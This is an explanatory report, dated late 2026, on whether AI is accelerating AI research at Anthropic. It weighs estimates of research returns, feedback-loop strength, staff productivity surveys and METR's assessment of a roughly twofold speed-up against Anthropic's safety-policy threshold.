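By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI was probably the main reason. METR concluded this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of access to the company's data. Two months before the report appeared, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Both findings can be true, because a loop strength of about 0.5 is enough to double the pace of progress while a company keeps adding people and chips. The gap between the true strength and 1 is much less certain.

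### Estimates of r from older fields

Most estimates of the returns to research, r, come from fields with longer records than language models have. Epoch AI compared how fast efficiency grew in each field with how fast the number of researchers grew. Forethought collected the results and added its own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
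| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in the use of data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition has the best data, but even there the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is the weakest. Its value of 4 comes from dividing the typical algorithm's 28% annual efficiency gain by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, which was about 7% a year. But most programmers do not work on better algorithms, and Forethought warns readers not to rely on the figure.

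Forethought thinks that r for AI software could be up to twice as high as these figures suggest because developers also improve models after training, and perhaps twice as high again because better software gives models new abilities. Its best guess was therefore between 1 and 4, but it lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in all these fields had ever more computing power, and a software explosion would have to happen without that growth. The range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so this evidence hardly favours either side.

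### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step to get their median of 1.2.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models further after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
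| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Small changes in these steps determine which side of the threshold the answer falls on. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2 because small machine learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 gives a final answer of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5.

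They then simulated what would happen after AI took over all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. For each simulation, they drew an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32, an r of between 0.4 and 3.6, and a ceiling on software efficiency of between a million and ten million billion times the starting level. The simulations gave these rough probabilities.

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
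|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software and half to more computing power, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of overall progress.

Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump rather than from feedback. At the median speed-up of 8, a year would bring eight years of software progress, equal to four years of total progress, even if the pace never rose again. The chance that progress accelerates after the jump is also about 60%, but that number follows from the range Davidson and Houlden chose for r. If values are spread evenly between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, 58% of them lie above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Davidson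 and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate the feedback at today's AI companies by multiplying three numbers. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

1. **Returns to research.** They took algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. Staff and chips also roughly triple, so research effort does too. The returns are therefore ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.
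2. **Capability gained from efficiency.** Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points whenever training computation grew 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation.
3. **Research gained from capability.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when the index rises by one point. They had almost no direct evidence for it.

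Growth accelerates if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The first two are 1 and 6.5, so the third has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. At that value, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, those points double research effort, and the doubled effort doubles efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, Anthropic would have had to get about 15% more research done by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

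The estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, staff said the model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The loop strength is therefore 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56.

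This answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table repeats the calculation for other published estimates and keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

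The tenfold estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, counts improvements at every stage of development, and it puts the loop over the threshold. But it fits poorly with the other numbers. If each doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, tenfold gains would add 15 points a year, and training runs that grow fourfold a year would add another 9, for a total of 24. Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points, so either efficiency grows more slowly than tenfold a year or each doubling is worth less than 4.5 points. Either correction would lower the loop strength.

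The productivity figure is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the loop strength falls to 0.28. The fourfold gain and the 16 points also belong to different models, and a person who works four times as fast does not produce four times as much research if they have to wait for experiments. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the latest few points helped far more than the first few, today's loop could be much stronger than the average suggests. In a research note, two METR economists called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

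### What developers say and what trials find

The best-designed study of AI and programming, which is also one of the oldest, is a 2025 METR study that found AI tools from early that year made experienced open-source developers less productive. Later evidence suggests that AI increases productivity, but it consists mostly of people's own estimates. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Mythos Preview. By November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model estimated a gain of around 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

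People are poor judges of this. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them, and cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers are. The 12-fold figure has similar weaknesses, since it comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack.

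Output figures avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research because AI tends to write more lines for the same job.

If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the rise in their self-reports may still be informative. Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort has to double for every 4.5 index points. If all research effort doubled since Mythos 5, as the reported doubling might suggest, and the new internal model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the loop was above the threshold over those months. If labour has only half the weight in research, the new model would have to score less than about 2.3 points higher for the loop to be above the threshold. Answering the question would require a reliable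 measure of productivity and the scores of the unreleased models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had access to those scores when its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October 2026. Using the company's own version of Epoch's index, they found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

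METR's overall judgement was a doubling, though Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's full range as a factor of 1.3 to 3. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which companies can measure most easily. Cunningham and colleagues would expect slower progress on vaguer work if the acceleration is narrow.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer fits when unreleased internal models are included. The same essay reports that six weeks earlier Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

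METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, an estimate that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. If the pace doubled, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that the company had not started to increase its training computation more quickly. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

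Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep competitors from using it to speed up their own work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of it.

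Hyperdimensional reports that employees of rival companies, writing in a personal capacity, objected that the public version lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The second objection does not contradict METR's finding about training runs, because a company also uses chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. If those uses grew faster than before, some of the speed-up came from buying more chips. Some of those extra chips would have run the AI researchers, so the effect of better AI is hard to separate from the effect of more AI.

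METR's independence makes its finding more credible. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. The finding was also inconvenient for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at just this point.

### Anthropic's own threshold

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

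In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

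METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic already had.

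The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters for the policy but hardly matters for runaway growth. No known mechanism starts at a factor of 2, and every published estimate has a margin of error several times as large as that difference.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

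First, a model's capability depends on both algorithms and training computation. If each contributes half of progress and computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Second, researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and experiments have equal weight and the supply of experiments has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

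Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that this raises the necessary gain to about 10 times. She compares it to each researcher living ten days for every day in the outside world, which would help more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues.

Her result is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement depends on giving labour and experiments equal weight. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as it did in Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's spending, labour has to rise by the cube of the factor, or 8 to 27 times, even before the third step. Still, the calculation shows that large self-reported gains are consistent with only a doubling of progress.

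Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

### What a doubled pace says about loop strength

A feedback loop well below the threshold can double the pace of software progress. Suppose a company's staff and chips grow at a steady rate and the loop strength is s. Each gain from staff and chips leads to further gains through AI, so software progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times the pace they would produce without feedback.

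| Loop strength | Pace of software progress compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply a strength of 0.56, at which software would progress a little more than twice as fast as it would without AI's help. Cotra's first step requires software to progress three times as fast, which takes a strength of 0.67. The strength needed may be lower, because larger training runs also make AI a better researcher. METR's finding therefore fits a strength of around 0.5 well. It would also fit a loop that had just passed 1, since growth might not look dramatic in the first year of a runaway process.

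Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to grow stronger with each generation of models. If it does, AI research could speed up a great deal before the feedback loop could sustain its own acceleration.

### Why a steady trend can hide a stronger loop

In September, before METR's findings, Naam (2026) made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interpreting OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. Those results do not conflict with METR's, which concern a different company. Even a steady trend at that company would not establish that the feedback was constant, because people and chips also contribute to the trend.

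Suppose ideas get harder to find so quickly that research effort must triple each year for efficiency to keep tripling. The table shows three years in which efficiency triples every year.

| Year | Growth in effort from people and chips | Growth in effort from better AI | Total growth in effort | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | none | 3-fold | 0 |
| 2 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.37 |
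| 3 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold | 0.63 |

The efficiency figures alone show a perfectly straight line, even though AI has gone from contributing none of the growth in research effort to contributing most of it. (The loop strengths assume that all the improvement in AI comes from better algorithms.) The same thing can happen if staff and chips keep growing as before but ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that AI's help only offsets the added difficulty.

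Growth in inputs can also make the feedback look stronger than it is, since buying chips faster speeds up progress without changing the feedback. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing used for coding agents may mean that AI became much more useful, but it also means that research effort grew faster than the threefold rate in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the returns to research fall to 0.5 and the necessary gain per index point doubles to 31%.

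### What companies and forecasters expect

Leaders of AI companies mostly say the loop is getting stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the blog post *2027*, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models. These people see data that outsiders do not, but they also have products and shares to sell. Amodei's request is harder to explain as salesmanship, though slowing the whole industry would also protect a company that was ahead.

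Forecasters were more cautious when METR asked them in August 2025 whether growth in effective computing power, which combines algorithms and training computation, would triple by 2029. The typical expert gave this a 20% chance, and the typical superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave it 8%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is a doubling, with a tripling at the top of its range. That estimate is based on one company's progress on benchmarks, which is a different measure from effective computing power, but the forecasts now look too low.

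Independent researchers mostly lack the data to judge how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) found it unclear how much AI was accelerating AI research. AI companies do not systematically report how much research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. By then, no company had disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda.

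Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could fill the gap by publishing how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the company and how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI. A trial that randomly gave teams different amounts of research labour and computing power for experiments would be ideal but expensive. It would be cheaper to vary AI labour instead of human labour, and cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
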